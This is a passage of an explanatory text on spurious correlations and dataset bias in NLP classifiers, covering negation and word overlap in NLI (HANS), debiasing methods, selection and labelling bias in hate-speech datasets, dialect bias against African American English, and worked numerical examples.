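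The formula also has a gap that particularly affects "not". Sufficiency counts only texts that don't already have the label. In Eisenstein's invented restaurant language, every positive sentence without "wasn't" has the form "was delicious", and changing "was" to "wasn't" makes each of them negative. The sufficiency of "wasn't" for negative sentiment is therefore 1 and its spuriousness is 0. Yet a classifier that called every sentence with "wasn't" negative would be wrong about "wasn't disappointing". The formula leaves out this error because "was disappointing" is already negative. The result should be less extreme in NLI, where adding "not" to an entailed hypothesis usually produces a contradiction and adding it to a neutral one usually doesn't. If the two are equally common, the sufficiency of "not" should be nearer one half than zero.

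A sufficient word usually means one that keeps the label the same whatever the rest of the text says. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) estimates sufficiency in roughly this way, but for a model's prediction instead of the true label. The method keeps a word, uses a language model to replace other parts of the sentence with harmless text, and counts how often the classifier still predicts hate speech. In "I hate women", the word "women" should be necessary, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but it should not be sufficient. For one BERT classifier, the sufficiency of "women" in hateful test sentences was 0.29, and that of "Muslims" was 0.81. The same classifier flagged 2% of neutral or friendly sentences about women and 78% of those about Muslims.

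### HANS and the overlap cue

Many tests of reliance on word overlap use HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced this set of sentence pairs to expose three mistaken assumptions.

| Assumption | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| A premise entails any sentence that uses only its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
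| A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| A premise entails any complete grammatical unit in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

A model trained on MultiNLI can usually rely on the assumption about shared words. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support it and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation and keep the assumption.

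HANS has ten sentence templates for each of the three assumptions it tests. The hypothesis follows from the premise in five of them and doesn't in the other five. Each template yields 1,000 pairs, for 30,000 in total. BERT and three older models, all trained on MultiNLI, were right about nearly every pair in which the hypothesis followed. When it didn't follow, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. Crowd workers also found HANS hard, but they scored 75% when the hypothesis followed and 77% when it didn't, so difficulty alone can't explain why the models did so much worse on the second kind of pair.

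A pure overlap rule doesn't explain the errors either. BERT was right 39% of the time on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but never when the subject and object changed places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". In both kinds of pair, the first sentence contains every word of the second. In more recent tests by Ravuru and Srivastava, RoBERTa-base averaged 80.5% on HANS non-entailments that reuse the premise's words in a new arrangement, but 30.2% on those that copy an unbroken run of them.

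Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with ordinary MultiNLI examples in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MultiNLI, entailment | MultiNLI, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

RoBERTa-large appears to depend heavily on overlap when tested on HANS, but hardly at all when tested on MultiNLI. The results differ because changing the label while holding overlap fixed means changing something else too, and the score then also depends on whether the model can handle that change. The HANS non-entailments require a model to understand passives and adverbs like "probably", which are rare in MultiNLI. The MultiNLI score could err in the opposite direction and understate the model's dependence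 on overlap. If negated premises are as common among these MultiNLI examples as among the 261 that McCoy and colleagues counted, a model could get many of them right by following the negation.

McCoy and colleagues also retrained the models with 30,000 extra examples built like HANS, and most then did very well on HANS. To check whether BERT had only memorized the templates, they left some sentence types out of the extra examples. BERT handled several of the missing types, but it scored 0% on passive premises that entail their hypotheses. The extra training data still contained passive premises that don't entail their hypotheses, so BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means non-entailment.

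### An irrelevant cue for comparison

Joshi and colleagues tested whether needed features respond differently to the usual remedies than irrelevant ones do. To create a cue that is certainly irrelevant, they added "!!" to the end of some MultiNLI hypotheses and removed it from others, so that 25% of examples had it and 90% of those were neutral. They then compared this cue with word overlap in RoBERTa-large. The results describe fine-tuned models from 2022.

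Balancing the data is one such remedy. For each feature, Joshi and colleagues divided the examples into two groups, either with and without "!!" or with overlap above 80% and below 20%. They discarded examples until the labels were equally common within each group, trained a model on one group, and tested it on both. A model that ignores the feature should do about equally well on either. Accuracy barely differed for "!!", but models trained on high-overlap examples did badly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label in the training data.

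Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the different knowledge that the groups require. To see that "It stayed cold for the whole week" still holds when "entire" replaces "whole", you need to know that the two words are synonyms. To see that a man who lives in northern Canada "stays in a cold place", you need to know that northern Canada is cold. Balancing the data can break the link between overlap and the label, but it can't give a model that knowledge. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the "!!" groups need differ only in punctuation, while high- and low-overlap pairs differ in many ways. But in real text, groups that differ in a needed feature will usually differ in many other ways too.

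Another remedy is to remove the feature from the model's internal representation, the list of 1,024 numbers that RoBERTa-large computes for each input. In iterative null-space projection, a researcher trains a simple linear classifier to detect the feature from those numbers, deletes the direction it used, and repeats until detection fails. Removing "!!" had little effect on NLI accuracy. For word overlap, detection fell sharply after about 300 rounds, and accuracy on high-overlap non-entailments fell with it. For negation, accuracy held up much longer and then dropped suddenly. Ravuru and Srivastava had a similar result with a different erasure method. Removing the features that BERT relied on, which included overlap, negation and sentence length, lowered its accuracy on MultiNLI by about 15 points.

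Earlier researchers were surprised to find that training methods meant to reduce reliance on a cue could make the cue easier to detect in the representation. Joshi and colleagues explain that a model has to represent "not" to handle "not good" correctly. They measured detectability with a compression score, where a higher number means the cue is easier to recover.

| Training method | Word overlap | Negation | "!!" |
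|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Group-DRO | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |

Subsampling discards examples until the feature and the label are independent, and Group-DRO concentrates on the group with the highest error. Product of experts and debiased focal loss give less weight to examples that the cue alone would classify correctly. None of the four methods made overlap or negation harder to detect in the model's representation. Subsampling and Group-DRO made "!!" much harder to detect, but product of experts made little difference and debiased focal loss made none, so the contrast between the two kinds of feature is less general than Joshi and colleagues suggest. After subsampling, a linear classifier could still tell with 97.7% accuracy whether "!!" was present,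 so finding a feature in a model's representation is poor evidence that the model misuses it.

### When invariance is the wrong test

One way to test whether a classifier relies on an irrelevant word, such as "Spielberg", is to replace it with another director's name and see whether the prediction changes. The prediction should stay the same, because the label is counterfactually invariant to the name. The same test gives the wrong result for "not". A model that handles negation correctly should change its prediction when the word is replaced, so it would fail the test, while a model that ignores negation would pass.

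When a word such as "not" is necessary for determining the correct label, Joshi and colleagues recommend testing whether it is also sufficient for the model's prediction. You keep the word in place, vary the rest of the text so that the correct label changes, and check whether the prediction changes too. HANS does this for word overlap between premise and hypothesis. Two such sets can give results as different as those from HANS and MultiNLI, so a low score on one set is weak evidence until sets constructed in other ways give the same result.

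A model can react to a negation and still answer wrongly, so a test needs to check both. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight language models, including Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, on 648 pairs of prompts that differed only by a negation. In 95% to 98% of pairs, the negation shifted the model's preference between two candidate answers in the right direction, but often not by enough to change the answer. The models were right on 92% to 97% of the prompts without a negation and on only 45% to 58% of those with one, where guessing would give 50%. One typical error was to answer that an animal that cannot fly is a bird. Switching off attention in the later layers raised Llama-3.1's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%, so those layers, which favoured words associated with the unnegated phrase, caused some of the errors.

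Some features should have only a moderate effect on a classifier's prediction. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, give the example of a score such as "8/10" in a film review, which can mislead a classifier when the text is clearly negative but helps when the text is ambiguous. They propose estimating the feature's effect on the label and training the model to match that effect. They tested this with BERT on reviews containing either a high score (7 to 9) or a low one (2 to 4). The table gives accuracy in percent.

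| Training | All reviews | Negative reviews with a high score | Positive reviews with a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 5.8 | 20.8 |
| Score deleted from the text | 78.7 | 79.4 | 69.3 |
| Effect trained towards the estimate | 89.4 | 15.3 | 43.3 |
| Effect trained towards zero | 89.3 | 33.3 | 46.8 |

Deleting the score lowered overall performance by ten points, which supports the claim that the score carries useful information. The case for matching the estimated effect is weaker, because training the effect towards zero did about as well overall and better on reviews whose score conflicts with the text. On two sets of toxic comments, matching the estimate did better than training towards zero, but by less than a point.

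Ravuru and Srivastava do not treat negation as a needed feature. They call overlap and negation "logically independent" of whether one sentence follows from another, and their method depends on removing such features without changing the label. In one of their examples, the hypothesis denies that temples in Nepal can be pagodas, on the grounds that "no one knows this construction style". The rewritten version says that the temples "cannot" be pagodas because the style "is unknown", and it still contradicts the premise.

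The disagreement comes mostly from Joshi and colleagues replacing one word and leaving the rest of the sentence alone, while Ravuru and Srivastava allow the rest to change. Their rewrite removes "no" but expresses the same negation through "cannot" and "unknown", which were not on their list of negation words. The sentence needs a negation, but not that particular word. Needed words can therefore be tested for invariance too, as long as the replacement preserves the meaning. BERT failed this test, because its probability for contradiction fell by an average of 7.9 points when rewrites removed the listed negation words from hypotheses.

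### The cost of estimating necessity and sufficiency

These probabilities can't be calculated from a dataset alone, because they concern the labels of texts that no one has written. Joshi and colleagues had a language model fill in replacements for each feature, then labelled 20 randomly chosen results themselves. They estimated a necessity of 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for the punctuation cue. These estimates are enough to separate the needed features from the irrelevant one, but not to rank negation above overlap, because an estimate of 0.8 from 20 examples is compatible with a true value from about 0.6 to 0.9. They give no estimates of sufficiency, although their spuriousness score depends on it.

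Word counts alone can't distinguish irrelevant words from words that matter only in context. In Eisenstein's restaurant language, "pizza" and "wasn't" can both be uninformative about the label, yet the probability of necessity is 0 for "pizza" and 1 for "wasn't". Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that data can generally only bound such probabilities, and that exact values require further assumptions, such as monotonicity, which means that a cause never prevents its effect. Negation violates monotonicity because adding "not" makes some sentences negative and others positive. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) therefore uses a lower bound on a combined probability of necessity and sufficiency to estimate which components of a classifier's last layer are causal.

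Necessity and sufficiency are easier to measure for a model's predictions than for the true label, because the model can label every altered text, so no person has to. This still takes a lot of computation. Balkır and colleagues, for example, generated about 100 altered versions for each word in a sentence. For the true label, Joshi and colleagues think that knowledge of the language and the task is often enough to judge whether a feature's necessity is high or low. Intuition is enough to see that swapping "Titanic" for another title rarely changes a reviewer's opinion, but it is much harder to judge how much "8/10" should count against a hostile paragraph.

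## What dataset bias means and how it enters text data

The meaning of "biased" depends on what the speaker is comparing the dataset with. Researchers who work on text use at least four outside standards. They also use the word in a fifth, narrower sense, where they compare the dataset only with itself.

| Sense | Standard of comparison | What you need to know to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection bias | The texts and writers the classifier will meet in use | Who writes those texts, and about what |
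| Annotation artifact | The task as its designers intended it | Which clues should not be enough to solve the task |
| Labelling bias | The correct labels | What the correct label is |
| Social bias | A norm of fair treatment | Which differences between groups are unfair |
| Lexical bias | The dataset's own base rate | Nothing beyond the dataset |

In *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019) describe bias as a gap between an actual distribution Q and an ideal distribution P. Let A be some attribute of people, such as age. Selection bias then means that

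Q(A in the training data) differs from P(A where the classifier will be used)

and labelling bias means that

Q(label | A) differs from P(label | A)

Shah and colleagues let the researcher choose P, and warn that the present state of the world may not be the ideal. For example, a system that mostly uses male pronouns for computer scientists may match today's workforce, but many people would still object to it. Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021) add in *Five sources of bias in natural language processing* that a bias is neither good nor bad in itself. It can be a reasonable expectation when there is no other evidence, but it causes trouble when someone keeps it despite contrary evidence or applies it where it doesn't belong.

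Other authors use "bias" differently. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) quotes papers in which "dataset bias" means uneven performance across groups, and others in which "bias" means that predictions depend on an attribute such as gender. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that several papers call spurious correlations dataset biases, but treats bias mainly as a cause of them. Barriere (2024), in *Fantastic Biases (What are They) and Where to Find Them*, uses the word for a model's reliance on spurious correlations. "Bias" can thus mean a flaw in how data is collected, the resulting association in the data, or the behaviour of a model trained on the data.

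### Which texts get into the dataset

The best-known case of selection bias in language research is the "Wall Street Journal effect". For decades, developers used newspaper articles from the 1980s and 1990s, written mostly by educated, middle-aged white men, to train programs that identify nouns and verbs. Hovy and Prabhumoye report that these programs are markedly less accurate on text by people under 35 and by ethnic minorities. Selection bias depends on what a program is used for, so the same articles would be representative training data for a program that only had to process the *Wall Street Journal* of that period.

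Some selection is hard to avoid in datasets of abusive language because abuse is rare. One estimate is that 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, so a random sample of 10,000 might contain as few as ten examples. Most dataset builders therefore search for abuse where they expect to find it. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) examined how this affected a widely used set of 16,165 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. The search had brought in many tweets about whether women should be football commentators, and many of those were sexist. As a result, "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the four words most strongly associated with abuse. In a Twitter dataset closer to a random sample, the top words were insults, slurs and swear words.

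Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the football-heavy data and gave it 500 new tweets that mentioned "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were, so at least 93% of the tweets it flagged were not abusive. They also deleted 25 topic words, such as "football", that they judged unrelated to abuse. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged tweets that are abusive with the share of abusive tweets it flags, fell from 80.5 to 74.7 on the dataset's own test examples. The topic words had therefore been raising the published scores.

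Two authors had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and one had written 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier could do well by learning to recognize three people's writing styles. In another dataset, also collected through a targeted search, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. A search strategy can therefore associate a group's name with a negative label even when annotators make no mistakes.

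Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) built *HateDay* from a random sample of the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, rather than from targeted searches. It has 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The researchers tested existing hate-speech detectors on this sample and on academic datasets, using average precision, which is high when a model ranks hateful tweets above non-hateful ones. The mean score was 40% on the academic data and 9.4% on the random sample.

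That drop overstates the effect of unrepresentative topics and wording, because average precision tends to fall when hate becomes rarer, even if the model is just as good at telling hateful tweets from others. A model that ranked tweets at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful tweets. But hate is rare in real use, so a platform that relied on the academic scores would get far more false alarms than it expected. Tonneau and colleagues also found differences in content. The academic datasets emphasized different targets from those attacked most often that day, and many of the detectors' false alarms were tweets that were rude but not hateful. The drop varied considerably by language. The score of Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, fell from 58.9% to 10.1% on English but only from 40.1% to 37.7% on French.

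### How people write the examples

Some tasks have no natural population of texts to sample. People write NLI hypotheses only to build datasets, so it makes little sense to ask whether those in SNLI are representative. The standard of comparison is instead the task, which was to judge how two sentences are related. The crowd workers' habit of negating a sentence to contradict it is an annotation artifact because it lets a classifier find the label without judging how the sentences are related.

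Some habits are specific to individual writers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied such habits in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, using MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A small number of workers had written most of each dataset. The researchers first trained BERT with and without a code identifying each example's writer. Then they excluded all examples by certain writers from the training set and tested the model on those examples. The last column shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a random split of the same size, for five groups of five writers who had each contributed little.

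| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without writer code (%) | Accuracy with writer code (%) | Change on unseen writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2 | 56.4 | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6 | 55.3 | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9 | 84.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

Giving a model a code identifying each example's writer raised its accuracy on OpenBookQA by 4.2 points, even though the writer's identity should be useless for answering a science question. The gain on CommonsenseQA was small enough to be due to chance. A model may also be able to identify the writer from the text alone. When Geva and colleagues trained BERT to guess who had written an example, it recognized the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91, but its scores on MultiNLI stayed below 0.5.

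Geva and colleagues tested whether accuracy was lower on unseen writers simply because those writers produced harder questions. They took the most productive writers one at a time and moved between 10% and 30% of the writer's held-out examples into the training set, which should have helped little if the examples were just hard. Accuracy on the remaining examples barely changed on MultiNLI, but it rose quickly by 10 to 20 points on both question sets. There, the model had evidently learned something specific to each writer, which could include favourite subjects as well as phrasing. Geva and colleagues recommend that the test set come from different writers than the training set.

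Dataset builders can now have a language model write the examples instead. A dataset written by a single model is an extreme case of a dataset with few writers. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) recreated part of SNLI with GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, then trained BERT to label the hypotheses without seeing the premises. BERT was right 86% to 96% of the time. Gururangan and colleagues had reached 67% on the human-written SNLI with a simpler classifier, so the two results don't prove that language models leave more artifacts than people do. They do show that replacing the crowd workers doesn't remove the problem.

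### How people label them

Even a representative set of naturally written texts can have wrong labels. Hovy and Prabhumoye describe three ways this happens. Some annotators are careless. Others are careful but disagree because a text has more than one defensible label. For instance, if one annotator analyses "social media" as an adjective and a noun and another as a compound of two nouns, they will disagree every time the phrase comes up. Finally, annotators may not know the norms of the people whose writing they judge.

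*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) investigated this last problem in tweets written in African American English (AAE), a dialect many African Americans use. Some words that would be rude in other varieties of English are ordinary in AAE. In their test, the Perspective detector gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%, although AAE speakers understand both as harmless.

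Sap and colleagues estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in AAE, then compared the estimates with the labels in two large Twitter datasets. The estimates had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in the other. The researchers then trained a classifier on each dataset and checked its errors. The table shows the results for the first dataset as percentages. "White-aligned" tweets are those whose vocabulary is more typical of white users.

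| Tweets | Accuracy | Tweets not labelled offensive that the classifier called offensive |
|---|---|---|
| AAE | 94.3 | 46.3 |
| White-aligned | 87.5 | 9.0 |

Accuracy was higher for AAE even though the classifier wrongly flagged nearly half of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive. This is probably because annotators had labelled most AAE tweets in this dataset offensive, so a classifier that flagged nearly all of them would usually match the label. The error rates are also measured against the annotators' labels, so if an annotator and the classifier both misread a harmless greeting as offensive, the classifier's prediction counts as correct.

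A correlation between dialect and label doesn't prove that the labels are wrong. Sap and colleagues assume, in a footnote, that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and they say that checking this would take a deep understanding of the norms involved. The correlation could also come partly from how the tweets were collected. The first dataset came from a search for terms listed in a hate-speech database, which may pick up slurs that African Americans have reclaimed and use among themselves. But the second dataset is closer to a random sample, and the pattern appears there too. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found it again in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, where classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets labeled AAE tweets abusive substantially more often than tweets in standard American English.

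Sap and colleagues tested labelling more directly by asking crowd workers whether tweets could offend anyone. Some workers saw only the text, some also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and some were told to consider the author's likely race. For AAE tweets, the share of "yes" answers was 42.5% with the text alone, 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the race instruction. The words were the same in each condition, so the difference came from what the workers knew about the context. The experiment doesn't establish which answers were right. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), later research found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic, which is hard to explain by the content of the tweets.

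### When the standard is fairness

A model has social bias when its errors or outputs systematically disadvantage a group of people. The AAE results are an example, since people who write in that dialect would have more of their harmless posts removed. Flaws in selection or labelling often cause social bias, but a dataset can produce it without either. Shah and colleagues mention that texts refer to male doctors and female nurses more often than the reverse. A sample that reproduced those proportions exactly would have no selection bias relative to existing text, but a model trained on it could still learn the stereotype.

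*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term historical bias for cases where something relevant to a task depends on a sensitive characteristic such as gender, although in principle it should not. Whether it should is a judgement that cannot be made by comparing the data with the world. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) argue that all analysis of social bias depends on such judgements, and that researchers should state which behaviour is harmful, to whom, and why.

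They surveyed 146 papers on social bias in language technology and found that many don't do this. Some papers use "racial bias" for a sentiment model that gives different scores to sentences with names typical of Black and white Americans, and others use it for a toxicity model that penalizes AAE. The first problem concerns what a text says about people, and the second concerns who wrote it. Removing names or identity terms might help with the first but wouldn't help with the second. The papers' measurements often didn't match their stated concerns either. Thirty papers gave unfair distribution of resources or opportunities as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

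Another 47 papers were motivated by what Blodgett and colleagues call questionable correlations, between a system's behaviour and language associated with a group. Of the research on social bias, these papers come closest to work on spurious correlations. Yet the survey excluded papers on classifiers that exploit the wording of NLI hypotheses, because that bias isn't social. Researchers also disagree about what fairness means. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) treats it as an essentially contested idea whose meaning depends on context and politics. Two people could therefore accept every count from a dataset and still disagree about whether the dataset is socially biased.

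A model can also be more biased than its training data. Shah and colleagues cite a set of image captions in which 58% of the captions about a person in a kitchen mentioned a woman. Models trained on the set predicted a woman 63% of the time. Shah and colleagues call this overamplification and attribute it to the learning procedure, so even an accurate audit of the dataset would have underestimated how often the models predicted a woman.

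### Any correlation between a word and a label

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) use "bias" in a purely statistical sense in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*. They call a feature biased in a dataset if the labels of the examples that contain it are distributed very differently from the labels overall. For example, "nobody" is heavily biased in the SNLI training set because 99.5% of the examples containing it (2,368 of 2,381) are contradictions, compared with about a third of all examples.

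This definition is almost the same as the definition of a spurious correlation that follows from competency problems, and Serrano and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably when they discuss the word "nobody". They restrict their experiments to NLI and duplicate-question detection, where few people would argue that a single word is evidence for the label.

Counting words can reveal lexical bias, but it can't show what a dataset lacks. Hovy and Prabhumoye give the example "That was a sick performance!", which expresses approval when a teenager says it and disgust when an octogenarian does. A dataset with no young writers has selection bias. It could have no lexical bias, with perfectly balanced labels for every word in it, and still leave a classifier unable to recognize "sick" as praise.

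### A model of biased collection

Gardner and colleagues use a model to show how a writer's preference creates a correlation between a word and a label. The task has two labels, 0 and 1, and the writer draws examples from an imaginary pool in which every word is equally common with both. If an example contains a particular word and has label 0, the writer discards it with probability r and draws again. The writer keeps all other examples. For instance, if the word is "amazing" and label 0 means negative sentiment, the writer tends to discard negative reviews that contain "amazing".

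Half of the pool's examples with the word have label 1, and the writer keeps all of those. The other half have label 0, and the writer keeps a fraction 1 − r of them. Drawing a replacement doesn't change these proportions, because the same rule applies to every draw. The share of kept examples with label 1 is therefore

P(y = 1 | word) = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1 / (2 − r)

If the writer discards none of the label-0 examples that contain the word, r is 0 and the share of kept examples with label 1 is 0.5. If the writer discards all of them, both r and the share are 1. A fairly mild preference, such as an r of 0.2, moves the share about five and a half percentage points away from balance. Of 1,000 examples in the pool that contain the word, the writer keeps all 500 with label 1 and 400 of the 500 with label 0, so the share is 500/900, or 0.556.

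Collecting more data the same way doesn't change the expected share, p. If n of the collected examples contain the word, the share observed in a dataset varies around p with binomial variance p(1 − p)/n. For r = 0.2, this gives the following figures.

| Examples with the word (n) | Expected share with label 1 | Standard deviation | Range covering about 95% of datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.556 | 0.050 | 0.458 to 0.653 |
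| 1,000 | 0.556 | 0.016 | 0.525 to 0.586 |
| 10,000 | 0.556 | 0.005 | 0.546 to 0.565 |

With 100 examples, the word could easily look balanced. With 1,000 it rarely would, because the range no longer includes 0.5. Gardner and colleagues write that realistic datasets deviate more and more from a competency problem as they grow, but in this model the size of the skew stays constant and only the evidence for it grows. (Their paper prints the variance as ((1 − r)/(2 − r)²)²/n, which squares a factor that belongs there once. At r = 0.2 the printed formula makes the standard deviation half as large as it should be. The argument about sample size holds either way.)

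Adding writers can reduce bias that adding data can't, as long as the writers' preferences differ. If one writer discards a fifth of the examples that pair the word with label 0, and another discards a fifth of those that pair it with label 1, the share returns to 0.5 when both contribute equally. The personal habits Geva and colleagues found might cancel out this way across a large enough group. Gardner and colleagues point out that shared habits won't cancel out. Writers who read the same instructions or hold the same prejudices will skew the data in the same direction, however many there are. For the same reason, a test set written by new writers can expose a model that has learned individual styles, but not one that has learned a habit common to all crowd workers.

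Gardner and colleagues offer the model as an approximation of the resulting data, not as an account of how people write examples, and it fits some cases better than others. With a single discard rule, a word can only become rarer than it was in the pool. This assumption is reasonable for "amazing" but odd for negation in NLI, where crowd workers created a correlation by using certain words more. The model also treats each word separately, so it can't describe a writer who avoids a particular combination of words. And r means the same thing for "amazing" as for "gay", so the formula doesn't show whether a skew disadvantages anyone.

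The model also assumes that every label is correct. Suppose instead that the writer discards nothing, but annotators mistakenly give label 1 to a fraction q of the label-0 examples that contain the word. The recorded share with label 1 is then 1/2 + q/2, which is again 0.556 if q is 1/9. The word's counts would look the same in both datasets, but the first needs the examples that the writer discarded, while the second needs new labels. Having the same annotators label more texts would repeat the mistake.

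## How one word can produce both problems, and when only one appears

Wang and Culotta introduce spurious correlations with two examples, "Spielberg" in film reviews and words for ethnic groups in online comments. If Spielberg makes a bad film, a classifier that relies on his name will misjudge its reviews. A classifier that relies on words for ethnic groups may flag too many harmless comments about those groups. Because a classifier can learn the same weight for "Spielberg" and for the name of an ethnic group, the weight alone can't explain why only the latter raises a question of fairness.

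### A constructed example

In this invented example, a dataset has 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are toxic. An identity term appears in 200 of the toxic comments and in 200 of the 9,000 harmless ones. The 10% share of toxic comments is realistic, since Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021), in *SS-BERT*, count 10.17% in a Wikipedia dataset of 159,571 comments.

Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that starts from the base rate and multiplies the odds of the toxic label by one number for each word. That number is the word's likelihood ratio, its frequency in toxic comments divided by its frequency in harmless ones. (The method is "naive" because it assumes that, within each label, words occur independently of one another.) For the identity term,

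likelihood ratio = (200 / 1,000) / (200 / 9,000) = 9

odds of toxic = (1,000 / 9,000) × 9 = 1

P(toxic) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

If a comment's other words are all equally common in toxic and harmless comments, the term raises the probability of toxicity from 10% to 50%. This matches the data, where half of the 400 comments with the term are toxic. In a logistic regression, a weight of ln 9, or about 2.2, would have the same effect.

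Most comments also contain other evidence. Suppose their remaining words fall into three types, in the same proportions whether or not the term is present. A comment without the term starts slightly below the base rate, at 800/9,600, or 8.3%.

| Other wording | Share of toxic comments | Share of harmless comments | P(toxic) without the term | P(toxic) with the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit insult | 50% | 1% | 82% | 98% |
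| Heated, no insult | 30% | 10% | 21% | 75% |
| Neither | 20% | 89% | 2% | 18% |

If a website hides every comment that scores above 50%, whether it hides a heated comment depends on whether the comment contains the term. The site hides 22 of the 200 harmless comments with the term (11%) and 88 of the 8,800 without it (1%), so harmless comments that mention the group are eleven times as likely to be hidden. It also hides 160 of the 200 toxic comments with the term (80%), compared with 400 of the 800 without it (50%).

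This disadvantage exists even though the classifier's probabilities are exactly right for the dataset. Of the 80 heated comments with the term, 60 are toxic. The classifier makes 550 errors in 10,000 comments, and a version that ignored the term would make 590, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would keep the term.

Suppose the classifier moves to a site where members of the group talk to one another, and the term appears in 2,000 of the 9,000 harmless comments, with everything else unchanged. Only 9% of comments with the term are now toxic, but the classifier still multiplies their odds of toxicity by 9. It wrongly hides 220 harmless comments with the term, and its total errors rise to 730, while the version that ignores the term still makes 590. The false-alarm rate for harmless comments with the term is 11% on both sites, so the unfairness existed before the move, but the loss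 of accuracy appears only when people use the term differently.

Real data show a similar pattern in false alarms. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (*Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, 2019) sorted 405,130 comments from the Civil Comments platform by toxicity and by whether they mentioned any identity. Of the comments that mentioned one, 14.9% were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the others. Their counts give a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 for all identities together, far below 9, but individual terms can have much higher ratios. The Wikipedia figures for "gay" imply a ratio of around 13, though rounding in those figures makes this estimate very imprecise.

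Reichert and colleagues found that their models falsely flagged comments that mention identities two to three times as often as other comments, for example 3% against 1%. They also report two to three times as many missed toxic comments in that group (8% against 3%), whereas the classifier in the constructed example misses fewer when the term is present. These figures can't be shares of the toxic comments alone, because a model with so few misses and false alarms would rank toxic comments above harmless ones almost perfectly, and these models scored about 0.75 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. If the figures are shares of all comments, the models missed roughly half of the toxic comments in both groups. The gap in false alarms remains when they are recalculated as a share of harmless comments.

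Zhao and colleagues found similar false alarms from a BERT classifier, which flagged a comment that said men and women are segregated in mosques. But they object to the usual remedy of making a model ignore identity terms, because the terms can help it recognize an attack. In the constructed example, ignoring the term would prevent 20 false alarms but let 60 toxic comments through. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is, which the counts don't measure.

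### The same weight on a director's name

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 sentences from film reviews are half positive and half negative, and that "Spielberg" appears in 90 positive and 10 negative ones. The likelihood ratio is again 9, so the name raises an otherwise neutral sentence from 50% to 90% positive. A mildly critical word with a ratio of 1/3 would lower a neutral sentence to 25%, but a sentence about Spielberg only to 75%. If his next film is bad, the classifier will mistake mild criticism for praise. This will mislead anyone who relies on the ratings, but it won't disadvantage a social group.

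Grunenwald and colleagues measured this kind of error with actors' names. They inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive training reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. An ordinary classifier trained on these reviews correctly classified 75.9% of unaltered test reviews. Its accuracy rose to 87.0% when a review contained the name associated with its sentiment in training, and fell to 57.4% when it contained the other name.

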